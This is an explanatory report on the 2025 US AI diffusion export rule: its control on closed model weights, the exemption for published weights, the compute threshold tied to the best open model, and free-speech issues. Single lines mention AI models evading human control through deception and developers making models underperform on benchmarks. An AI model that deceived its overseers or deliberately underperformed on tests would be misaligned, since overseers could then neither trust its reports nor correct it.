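# The open-weight exemption in the 2025 US AI diffusion rule, and its threshold tied to the best open model

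## What did the 2025 rule control, and what happened to it?

The AI diffusion rule was a US export regulation of January 2025. It required licences for the most advanced closed AI models but exempted openly published models, however powerful they were. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

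In its control on models, BIS exempted all published models, as well as closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one. A developer anywhere in the world could therefore loosen the controls on closed models by releasing a better open one. Much of the rule dealt with advanced AI chips, setting a worldwide licence requirement and capping how much computing power most countries could buy.

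The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) opens with a long preamble in which BIS explains its reasons and summarises the provisions. The regulatory text follows and amends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting items with both civil and military uses. The preamble and the regulatory text are inconsistent in several places, and the regulatory text prevails because only it binds exporters.

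### Model weights and export licences

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. Its developers first design the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, and write it in code. The program becomes useful only through training, which passes large quantities of data through it while an algorithm adjusts a huge set of numbers to improve the outputs. These numbers are the model weights, which the rule also calls parameters. BIS observed that architectures are often public, or that a competent team can reverse-engineer them. The weights of an advanced model are harder to obtain because producing them takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more of computing. Once produced, however, they are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy and send across the world.

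The developer of a closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps that file private, though the public may still be able to use the model through a website or a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one whose developer has put the file online for anyone to download. The EAR's term for this is "published", which means available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination.

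An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a recipient abroad. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the American system in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision about the diffusion rule. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. Each entry on the list has a code, and the diffusion rule added 4E091 for the weights of advanced closed models.

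### The weapons concern

BIS justified the rule on national security grounds, and much of its reasoning concerned weapons. The preamble cited the US intelligence community's February 2024 threat assessment, which warned that AI could support advanced military applications, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance, and could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also cited an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could provide protocols and troubleshooting help that would enable people without expert training to design and produce a chemical or biological weapon at low cost.

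BIS was worried about what people would do with the models, and it gave two reasons for controlling the weights. First, developers of the most advanced models usually build in safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with dangerous tasks, and someone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. Second, a leak is close to irreversible. A terrorist organisation that obtained the weights once could have the model's full abilities permanently, and after a single diversion it would be hard to stop further copies from spreading.

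The evidence behind this was official assessment and expert opinion. BIS wrote that technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, would "significantly reduce the barriers" to threatening activities. BIS reported no test linking that amount of training to any particular kind of help with weapons, so the number was a judgment about where the next generation would begin.

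### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, the base threshold. BIS did not set the threshold lower because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign developers offered comparable models, so controlling them would have achieved little. The entry did not cover published weights or weights derived from them with a limited amount of further training.

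The licence requirement for weights covered by the entry applied to every destination, including close allies. It could also apply to models trained by foreign developers. Under a foreign direct product rule, weights produced abroad came under US jurisdiction if they were produced on computing equipment that was of a listed advanced type and subject to the EAR. BIS had found that many foreign developers were training on such equipment.

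BIS listed 19 destinations, consisting of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. If the company receiving the weights, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered outside this group, BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise.

The preamble is inconsistent on this point. In one passage BIS wrote that it would presume denial for "every license application" involving such weights, but a page later it wrote that it would presume approval for the listed destinations. The regulatory text, in section 742.6(b)(14), sets a presumption of denial only for companies headquartered outside those destinations, and no presumption for the rest. A Paris office of a company based in Dubai would therefore have faced the presumption of denial, even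 though France was a listed destination.

US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even when both people are in the same building. In the 2025 rule, BIS waived this licence requirement for permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in listed destinations, so an American developer would not have needed a licence for each foreign engineer with access to the weights.

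### How to count training operations

A threshold in operations needs a method of counting them, and BIS put one in the technical notes to 4E091. Its example is the simplest possible network, a single layer in which every input connects to every output. Call the number of weights N. To process one piece of training data, the network multiplies and adds once for each weight, which makes 2N operations. The program then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, and this takes twice as many, 4N. One piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and a training set of D pieces costs:

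training operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, each piece of data is a token, which is a word or part of a word. For a model with one trillion weights trained on ten trillion tokens, the count is 6 × 10^12 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^25. That is 60 percent of the base threshold, so 4E091 would not have applied. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would bring the count to 1.02 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

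The count covered all of a model's training, including later stages such as fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a finished model for particular uses. It excluded collecting and curating the data. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations in the first stage and 1.5 × 10^25 in later stages would have been controlled, although neither amount reached the threshold alone. Separate provisions applied when more than ten percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data that another model had generated.

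The definition covered the operations that all the steps of training require, and the formula was only an illustration. For large models that use only a fraction of their weights on each token, multiplying by the full number of weights would overstate the training compute. The natural reading of the definition is that it includes only the weights used for each token.

BIS used the number of training operations as a stand-in for a model's capability. It called the measure "a reasonable proxy" and cited research showing that, for a fixed architecture, models trained with more computation tend to perform better. It also acknowledged the measure's weakness and said it would consider better ones if they appeared. Elsewhere in the preamble, it noted that developers of closed models had private methods that drew more capability from the same computation, so two models with identical counts can differ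 a good deal in capability.

### Who could still receive or use controlled models

The licence requirement applied worldwide, but a standing permission called License Exception AIA ("Artificial Intelligence Authorization") greatly reduced its effect. Under section 740.27, a developer could send controlled weights without applying for a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a listed destination. The recipient also could not be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and had to store the weights in a facility that met specified security guidelines.

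An American company could therefore have kept a controlled model in its own data centre in Brazil, provided the site was secure enough. Giving the same model to a Brazilian company would have required a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. BIS wanted American developers to be able to serve foreign customers from nearby data centres, which it considered necessary to keep the US lead in AI.

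The Brazilian company could still have used the model remotely, because BIS placed no new restriction on access through applications and programming interfaces. Customers who use a model this way never hold its weights. In the preamble, BIS presented remote access as the way for people everywhere to benefit from the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. This also fit BIS's long-standing interpretation of "export". According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency had held in several advisory opinions that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Remote access still raises the weapons concern, but the developer's safeguards stay in place, and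 the developer can cut a user off.

### From issue to rescission

BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, and it took legal effect the same day. It appeared two days later in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. On a web page titled *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS gave companies 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025, to comply. They had a year to comply with the security guidelines attached to License Exception AIA.

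The new administration moved to rescind the rule on 13 May, two days before the deadline. In a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. It also promised a regulation to formalise the rescission. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not mention model weights or the exemption for published ones, so the release is not evidence that the administration objected to this part of the rule.

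A press release cannot repeal a regulation, however, so 4E091 remained in the regulations. In response to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect but that Commerce was acting as though it were not. GAO concluded that the blanket policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, when it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In it, BIS rescinded the regulations implementing the rule and stated that it had never enforced them. The document was mainly a new regulation on foreign access to AI chips, and BIS used it to keep two of the 2025 chip provisions. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirmed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)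 that BIS had removed 4E091, the entry for model weights, from the control list. Because the entry was never enforced in its 22 months as law, any claim about its effects has to rest on its wording and on how open models have developed since.

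## Why did the Commerce Department leave published weights uncontrolled?

BIS gave four reasons for exempting published weights. The legal reason was that the exemption followed the agency's general practice with published technology. BIS also knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it assessed that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Finally, it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". BIS did not mention free speech, although opponents would very likely have raised it against any rule requiring a licence to publish.

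### General practice

In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it would not require licences for open weights, "consistent with its general practice". The Export Administration Regulations do not cover published technology, and BIS classed model weights as technology in entry 4E091. Published weights would therefore have needed no licence even if the entry had not exempted them. To control them, BIS would have had to remove the exemption and also change the definition of "published".

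BIS has made exceptions to that definition before. It still controls some published encryption software, as well as files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun. Because the agency can depart from its general practice by regulation, that practice does not explain why BIS left published AI weights uncontrolled.

A practical argument for leaving published weights uncontrolled is that export controls could not restrict access to them. In its frequently asked questions on *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS gave this reason for not controlling information in patents, which anyone can get from the public record and pass on. The argument is weaker for weights that a developer is about to publish, because the developer still controls who has them and a government could require permission for the upload. Khawam (2026), in *How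 Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

### Open models in January 2025

If BIS was right that no open model had passed 10^26 operations, the base threshold already left every open model uncontrolled, and the exemption changed nothing for models that existed when BIS wrote it. It would matter only once someone published a model larger than any open model BIS had been able to assess. The finding explains why the exemption seemed to have little downside in January 2025, but it does not justify exempting the larger models that came later.

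BIS said open models lagged behind closed ones because their developers had used less computing power and lacked closed developers' private methods. Neither cause was permanent, since open developers can buy or rent more chips and other researchers can rediscover private methods. BIS itself expected foreign sources to keep offering increasingly powerful models.

BIS wanted the most advanced weights to spread in stages, so that officials could understand the risks of each generation of models and develop mitigations before the weights spread worldwide. If open models trail closed ones by a year, officials have a year to prepare. However, the delay does not make the open model safer, and BIS's weapons concern about closed models would apply at least as strongly to an open model of the same capability.

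### The weighing of benefits and risks

BIS argued that open models are beneficial because more people can make full use of them. Small research groups can study the safety of open models and work on defences against AI risks such as cyberattacks. Small companies can build products that need expertise the leading AI developers lack. BIS gave the example of foreign-language translation, where it said small firms using open models had made many of the best applications. Governments and independent researchers can also examine the models for dangers. By contrast, BIS wrote, only the developer, those who negotiate access, and thieves can take full advantage of a closed model.

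These are real advantages, but BIS did not estimate their size or compare them with an estimate of the harm. Someone who accepted all of its facts could still reach the opposite conclusion by giving more weight to a small chance of a biological attack.

BIS limited its judgement to the present, writing that the benefits "currently outweigh the risks" and that it was "not today" imposing controls. But the exemption had no end date and no upper limit on capability, so if an open model had caught up with the closed ones, its weights would have stayed exempt until BIS wrote another rule.

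By July 2026 the judgement was under pressure. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. The US government nevertheless left them out of a later risk review of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributed this choice partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association.

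### The NTIA report of July 2024

BIS cited a report by another Commerce agency in its decision on open weights. The agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), advises the president on communications and information policy. President Biden had asked for the report in his October 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA invited public comment in February 2024, received 332 responses, held two public events, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that July.

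NTIA looked at large general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of weights, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. The executive order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. NTIA considered the effects of open release on public safety, geopolitics, society, and competition and research.

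NTIA assessed marginal risk, the risk that open release adds to what closed models, smaller models and other existing technologies already pose. Publishing a model adds little risk if an attacker could get the same help from a closed chatbot or a textbook. NTIA found that publication does have the two effects that worried BIS about leaks: users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. It also noted that users can run the model on their own computers, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to monitor.

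NTIA then compared three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence was insufficient to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

NTIA's plan had three steps. The government would first collect evidence by encouraging, or if necessary compelling, audits and disclosures from developers, and by supporting research on what particular models could do. It would then evaluate the evidence against benchmarks and definitions prepared in advance. If the risks had grown enough, it would restrict access to models or reduce the risks in other ways.

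The monitoring would mainly have looked at dangerous capabilities and at how long open models took to gain capabilities that the leading closed models already had. For dangerous capabilities, NTIA wanted the government to maintain portfolios of risks, each with indicators to track and thresholds for considering action. If a closed model became able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, a typical lag of 18 months would give officials time to restrict publication of open models or strengthen other defences, but a lag of three months would give them very little.

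NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arise only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. That may be soon enough for a closed model, whose developer can still change it or cut off access, but it is too late for an open one. Monitoring therefore works best when closed models reach each dangerous capability first and someone tests them promptly.

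BIS cited NTIA's conclusion on open weights but reached a firmer one. NTIA had found the evidence insufficient to settle the matter, while BIS determined six months later that the benefits outweighed the risks. BIS also required less evidence to control closed weights than NTIA had wanted before restricting open ones. It relied largely on expert judgement to control closed models, and left open models of the same generation to be monitored. This difference is harder to defend on grounds of weapons risk alone than on the view that publication is valuable in itself.

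### The definition of "published"

In the preamble, BIS mostly wrote about "open-weight" models, a loose term that can cover any model with downloadable weights, but the exemption in 4E091 depended on the narrower legal term "published". The difference would have mattered only for large models, where it could have decided whether a developer needed a licence.

BIS defines the term in section 734.7 of the EAR, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online edition, gives in full. Besides being available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", the technology or software must be unclassified. The section lists five examples of how it can become available:

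- subscriptions open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the information
- libraries and other collections open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that is generally accessible to the interested public
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a website open to the public
- submission to certain recipients, such as journal reviewers, with the intention of making the information public if they accept it.

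The usual kind of open release clearly counts as publication, because the developer posts the weights on a public website under a licence that lets anyone copy and share them. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models have such a licence, Apache 2.0, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

The definition applies only to Commerce's regulations. The State Department runs a separate system for military items, and its rules contain no matching exemption for information published on the internet, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023). The paper also calls Commerce's definition unclear, and indeed it is unclear whether several common ways of releasing weights meet it.

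### Licences with use restrictions

Many developers let anyone download their weights but forbid certain uses, such as weapons development. In the survey of model documentation that covered Qwen, 17.8 percent of models had custom licences with such terms, including Meta's Llama licence. Another 3.4 percent were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

A licence that bans certain uses does not obviously stop the weights from counting as published, because section 734.7 concerns restrictions on dissemination. A person who may not use a model to design weapons may still be free to give it to anyone. The question is harder when a licence also restricts redistribution, for example by allowing users to share the weights only with people who accept the same terms. NTIA noted that some AI licences restrict redistribution.

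BIS addressed a related question when it rewrote the definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), saying that the restrictions that matter "do not include copyright protections". A novel in a bookshop is published even though buyers may not print their own copies. If a licence for model weights only exercises copyright, its redistribution terms should not matter either.

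However, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes licences with behavioural restrictions as a type of copyright licence, but says it is unclear whether models can be copyrighted at all. If they cannot, the redistribution terms would be enforceable only as a contract, and BIS did not say that weights under contractual restrictions still count as published. Whether a given licence leaves the weights published could then depend on whether copyright protects them, which is unsettled.

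BIS's stated reasons favour treating these models as published. The NTIA report it relied on named Meta among the developers of models with widely available weights, and researchers and small companies benefit from such models in the ways BIS described. Still, the regulatory text does not settle the question, and a cautious lawyer would have asked BIS for a ruling.

### Gated downloads

Some developers ask users to give their names and accept terms before downloading weights. The weights still seem to count as published if everyone who fills in the form gets them. The 2016 guidance treats a library as open to the public even if it controls entry to prevent theft. It also treats a conference as open if organisers choose attendees for technical competence, as long as every qualified person is eligible and attendees may take notes.

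Weights are probably unpublished if only approved people can get them, as in the arrangements NTIA described in which vetted researchers receive the weights and the general public does not. BIS's guidance on conferences, which a developer might cite to argue otherwise, concerns events where people hear a presentation, and BIS has not extended it to downloads. Its guidance on theses suggests that such weights are unpublished, because a thesis that is not readily available in the university library does not count as published merely because it is available somewhere in the university.

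A developer that blocked particular countries could have faced stricter controls than one that released its weights to everyone. Suppose an American developer offered a large model to everyone except users in China. The weights would arguably not have been available to the public without restriction, so the developer might have needed a licence, or an exception, to send them to anyone abroad. If it had removed the block, the weights would have counted as published and the controls would not have applied.

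A developer could sell weights and still count as having published them, provided that anyone could buy them and buyers could pass them on, though few sellers would agree to the second condition. The current definition of "published" covers subscriptions open to anyone who wants to "obtain or purchase" the information, and it has no price limit. Price mattered more under the older guidance in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011), which treated a handbook that cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000 as unpublished because its price exceeded the cost of reproduction and distribution.

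### Leaked and stolen weights

A closed model's weights remain unpublished if a thief passes them privately to a foreign government. It is less clear whether they count as published if a thief or disgruntled employee posts them on a public website, because Section 734.7 requires that the weights have been made available to the public but doesn't specify by whom.

BIS knew about this gap. When it proposed the current wording, a commenter pointed out that the definition did not appear to cover information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". BIS agreed and replied that other laws deal with such cases. Other commenters worried that someone could deliberately abuse the definition or use a brief posting on an obscure website as a loophole. BIS answered that published technology is not subject to the EAR, and did not change the text.

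On a literal reading, leaked weights become published once they are openly available. The leaker would still face laws against theft, but people who later copied the weights abroad would not need export licences. BIS's guidance on research gives this reading some support. Under that guidance, the EAR do not restrict work that a scientist publishes in breach of a funding agreement, although the scientist may face penalties under other laws. But the scientist is the author of the work, and BIS has not said that a thief's posting has the same effect. Whether leaked weights counted as published could also have affected other companies, because the best published model set the level below which closed models were exempt.

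### Weights about to be released

Uploading weights to make them public is not itself a controlled export. BIS says in its guidance that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". A developer in California could therefore have uploaded a large model to a foreign website without a licence, as long as the upload made it available to everyone.

However, developers often share weights before release. They may send them to outside testers, the company that will host the download, or chipmakers that want the model to run well on their hardware. Section 734.7 protects advance copies sent to co-authors, editors and reviewers of publications, researchers conducting fundamental research, and organisers of open conferences. A foreign academic who tests a model and plans to publish the results might qualify. The list does not include foreign hosting companies or chipmakers,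 but it gives examples, and BIS could read it broadly.

The EAR also exclude technology arising from "fundamental research", which BIS defines as research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Companies as well as universities can do such research. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights when it trains the model could therefore argue that they fall outside the EAR from the start. BIS's guidance partly supports this argument, since it says that research results are exempt once a company has cleared its scientists to publish everything and they intend to do so. It is unclear whether training a commercial product counts as fundamental research.

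A developer might also share weights in good faith and then decide, after worrying test results, not to publish them. Under the guidance for fundamental research, a later decision to withhold results does not make earlier exports unlawful but may bring future ones under control. If the same approach applied to weights, the earlier sharing would remain lawful, even though copies of a model the developer now considered too dangerous to publish would already be abroad.

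### Free speech and the encryption cases

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require a speaker to get official permission before publishing. A licence requirement for uploading weights would likewise require permission before publication. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), one of the responses to NTIA, argued that the First Amendment constrains the government's ability to restrict the publication and use of open models.

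The argument relies on 1990s court cases about encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that the paper and the code were both speech and that restricting the paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

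The precedent is limited. A Ninth Circuit panel sided with Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said that what the code can do matters in weighing the government's interest in regulating it. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

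Critics of regulation apply these cases to AI by arguing that code is speech and that weights resemble code. They used this argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the First Amendment criticism of the bill "quite weak", though its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

The analogy between model weights and source code is open to doubt. The court in Bernstein's case emphasised that people write source code in a language other people can read. An algorithm produces weights by adjusting billions of numbers, and a programmer cannot read ideas in them as she could in code. On this view, publishing weights is closer to distributing a machine than to explaining how one works.

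Another Lawfare article takes the other side, arguing that large language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be treated as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. The article concedes that this is contestable. The argument also uses the encryption cases less directly, since it depends on what went into the model and what comes out rather than on whether anyone can read the weights.

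Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wrote that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. When governments have licensed speech, courts have asked for clear standards, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge. BIS's review of export licence applications under a presumption of denial would have fitted badly with those demands. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concluded that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

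By exempting published weights, BIS avoided having to defend in court a requirement to get a licence before publishing. Its controls on private transfers of closed weights were less open to a free-speech challenge, because a company that sends a secret file to a customer is not trying to address the public. The free-speech objection would have applied even if open models had become strong enough to undermine BIS's factual reasons for the exemption. But a court that accepted the objection would still have weighed the government's security interest, which grows as open models become more capable.

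## How did the best open model set the control threshold?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its exemption for closed models in Note 2 to 4E091. The exemption depended on the best published model, so a good enough open model would raise the threshold for closed models above 10^26 operations.

### Why BIS exempted weaker closed models

BIS reasoned in the preamble that because anyone can download the most powerful open model, a hostile government or terrorist group would have "no incentive to divert" the weights of a less powerful closed model. Refusing an export licence for the weaker model would lose its developer a sale without depriving the attacker of any capability. BIS also wanted to reduce the rule's economic impact on closed developers, who would otherwise have needed licences to export models less powerful than those available for free.

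The argument works for two models that differ only in overall quality, but real models have different strengths. A closed model could be worse than the best open one at mathematics, translation and programming but better at planning the synthesis of a toxin, perhaps because its developer trained it on laboratory data. Someone who wanted a chemical weapon would then have a good reason to steal it. A small group might also prefer a slightly weaker closed model if it runs on one chip and the open model needs a rack of expensive ones. BIS did not discuss either case.

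### Note 2, clause by clause

BIS's exemption covers closed models trained with fewer operations "than the number needed" to train a model as capable as the best published one. A closed model trained with exactly that number is not exempt. The closed model's developer counts its operations using the method in the technical notes.

N is the amount of computation that someone would need to match the best open model, which may differ from the amount its developer used. BIS specified that the estimate should assume "the most efficient 'published' methods" of training. Suppose an open developer uses 4 × 10^26 operations to train a model that published methods could match with 2.5 × 10^26. N is then 2.5 × 10^26. Now suppose another open developer has more efficient methods that it keeps secret, and uses only 10^26 operations to train a model that would take everyone else 3 × 10^26. N is then 3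 × 10^26, because the developer has published the weights but not the methods.

N must be the compute needed to train an equally capable model from scratch, although BIS did not specify this. If downloading the open model counted as matching it, N would be zero and the exemption would never apply. It is less clear whether the new model could learn from the open model's outputs, a published method that often takes little compute.

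The matching model must also be as capable "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and an aggregate combines the scores from several. BIS did not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine their scores.

The comparison is with "the most advanced" model that anyone has published, as section 734.7 defines "published". A Chinese company's release would count as much as an American company's. A developer that later took its download page offline would not lower N, since the model would still have been published.

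BIS then added the short sentence: to provide certainty, the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements".

### The threshold as a formula

A closed model needed a licence only if it met the base threshold and also failed to qualify under Note 2. So for closed models:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and N

If the best open model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold stays at its base of 10^26, and Note 2 has no effect because every model it exempts is already below that base. If the best open model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold rises to that number, and a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations can be exported without a licence.

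The effective threshold was probably 10^26 operations when BIS issued the rule, because BIS knew of no open model trained with more than that. It could have been higher only if some open developer had been far more efficient than the published methods allowed.

### Why N could rise but not fall

A more capable open model takes more compute to match, which raises N. A better published training method reduces the compute needed to match the same model, and this would have lowered N if BIS had not ruled it out in its sentence about algorithmic improvements.

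Without that sentence, a developer could have lost its exemption through no action of its own. For example, a company might have trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and lawfully copied the weights to customers in several countries while N was 2 × 10^26. If a university then published a technique that halved the computation needed for training, matching the best open model would take only 10^26 operations. If N fell to that figure, the company would need a licence for its next shipment of a model that was already abroad, even though neither its own model nor the best open one had changed.

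The table follows this company's model through two invented years.

| Month | Event | Operations needed to match the best open model | N | Effective threshold | Closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Best open model is fairly weak | 0.8 × 10^26 | 0.8 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Needs a licence |
| 6 | A much stronger open model appears | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Exempt |
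| 12 | A published method halves training costs | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Exempt |
| 18 | A slightly stronger open model appears | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Exempt |
| 24 | A far stronger open model appears | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Exempt |

The result for month 18 depends on how one reads the sentence. On a narrow reading, each open model has its own fixed number, and N changes to the new model's number when that model becomes the most advanced. N then drops to 1.2 × 10^26, and the company would need a licence because somebody had released a better open model, which is the opposite of what BIS intended. On the broader reading, N is the highest value it has ever reached. The table uses the broader reading, which fits BIS's stated aim of certainty.

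BIS ruled out decreases in N caused by algorithmic improvements but did not mention corrections, so N could still fall for other reasons. If a new benchmark showed that the best open model was weaker than previously thought, fewer operations would be needed to match it, and a developer relying on the old figure might have lost its exemption.

The one-way movement also weakened the link between N and capability. In month 12 of the example, a developer can use the new method to train a closed model with 1.9 × 10^26 operations. An equally capable model would have taken 3.8 × 10^26 with the old methods. The closed model is therefore well ahead of the best open model, but it is still exempt. The gap closes once an open developer uses the same method with as much computation. Until then, someone looking for a dangerous model has an incentive to steal the closed one.

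### The preamble and the regulation set different tests

In the preamble, BIS twice described the exemption as covering closed models that are "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". That wording compares capability, while the regulatory text compares numbers of training operations. BIS's paraphrase of Note 2 in the preamble also omits the reference to efficient published methods and the sentence that stops N from falling.

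The two tests would usually give the same result, but not when a developer is unusually good or bad at training models. We can take N to be 2 × 10^26.

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, using secret methods that achieve twice as much per operation as published ones. Matching it with published methods would take 3.6 × 10^26 operations, so it is clearly better than the best open model. It would need a licence under the preamble's test, but the regulation exempts it because its training took fewer than 2 × 10^26 operations.

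Another company might use 3 × 10^26 operations but train its model badly, perhaps on poor data. The model is worse than the best open model, and a competent team could have matched it with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The preamble's test would exempt it, but the regulation would not, because 3 × 10^26 is above the 2 × 10^26 threshold.

The regulatory text prevails, so the better model needs no licence and the worse one does. BIS's reason for the exemption supports the opposite result in both cases, because an attacker has a strong incentive to steal the better closed model and none to steal the worse one. BIS could also have foreseen the case of the efficient company, since it knew about closed developers' private methods.

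Some advice to exporters described the threshold as the preamble did. In *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote that closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models" were exempt from the controls even if trained with more than 10^26 operations. A client with the badly trained model could have wrongly concluded from that summary that it needed no licence.

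BIS did not explain why it wrote the regulation in operations, but a count of operations has practical advantages. Developers set a budget of operations before they start training, as BIS noted, so they can estimate early whether the finished model will need a licence, whereas they can't measure its capability until it exists. A count is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could have avoided control under the preamble's test by making its model underperform on the benchmarks. The regulation doesn't require anyone to test the closed model, because it applies the benchmarks only to the open model and to the hypothetical model that matches it.

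The disadvantage is that nobody can observe N. To estimate it, someone has to score the open models, decide which is the most advanced, identify the most efficient published methods, and work out how much training those methods would need to reach the same score. Small errors in scoring cause large errors in N. Suppose that each doubling of training operations adds four points to an aggregate score, and that the best estimate of N is 2 × 10^26. If the open model's true score is up to two points higher or lower, N changes by a factor of up to about 1.4, so it could be anywhere from 1.4 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^26. A developer that had trained a model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations could not tell whether the model was exempt.

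The allowance for further training of published models also depended on N, so an error in N would have affected developers who built on open weights.

### Who decided whether a model was exempt

Under Note 2, exporters could classify their own models by relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, and the Department of Energy. They could instead send BIS a classification request, a standard way for a company to ask the agency how the control list applies to its product.

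The preamble gives the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department a larger role than the regulation does. In the preamble, BIS described the most powerful open model as "determined by" the two agencies, as though their finding would settle the matter. Under the regulation, they only issue opinions that an exporter may rely on, "should such opinions have been published". BIS did not require the agencies to write any opinions or set a deadline for them.

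Neither BIS nor the two expert agencies appear to have issued any guidance or opinion under Note 2. In the preamble, BIS directed exporters to its website for guidance, but its page on the diffusion rule covers chip allocations, data centres and deadlines, not benchmarks or the best open model. BIS issued guidance when it announced the rescission in May 2025, but that guidance concerned chips and their diversion, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

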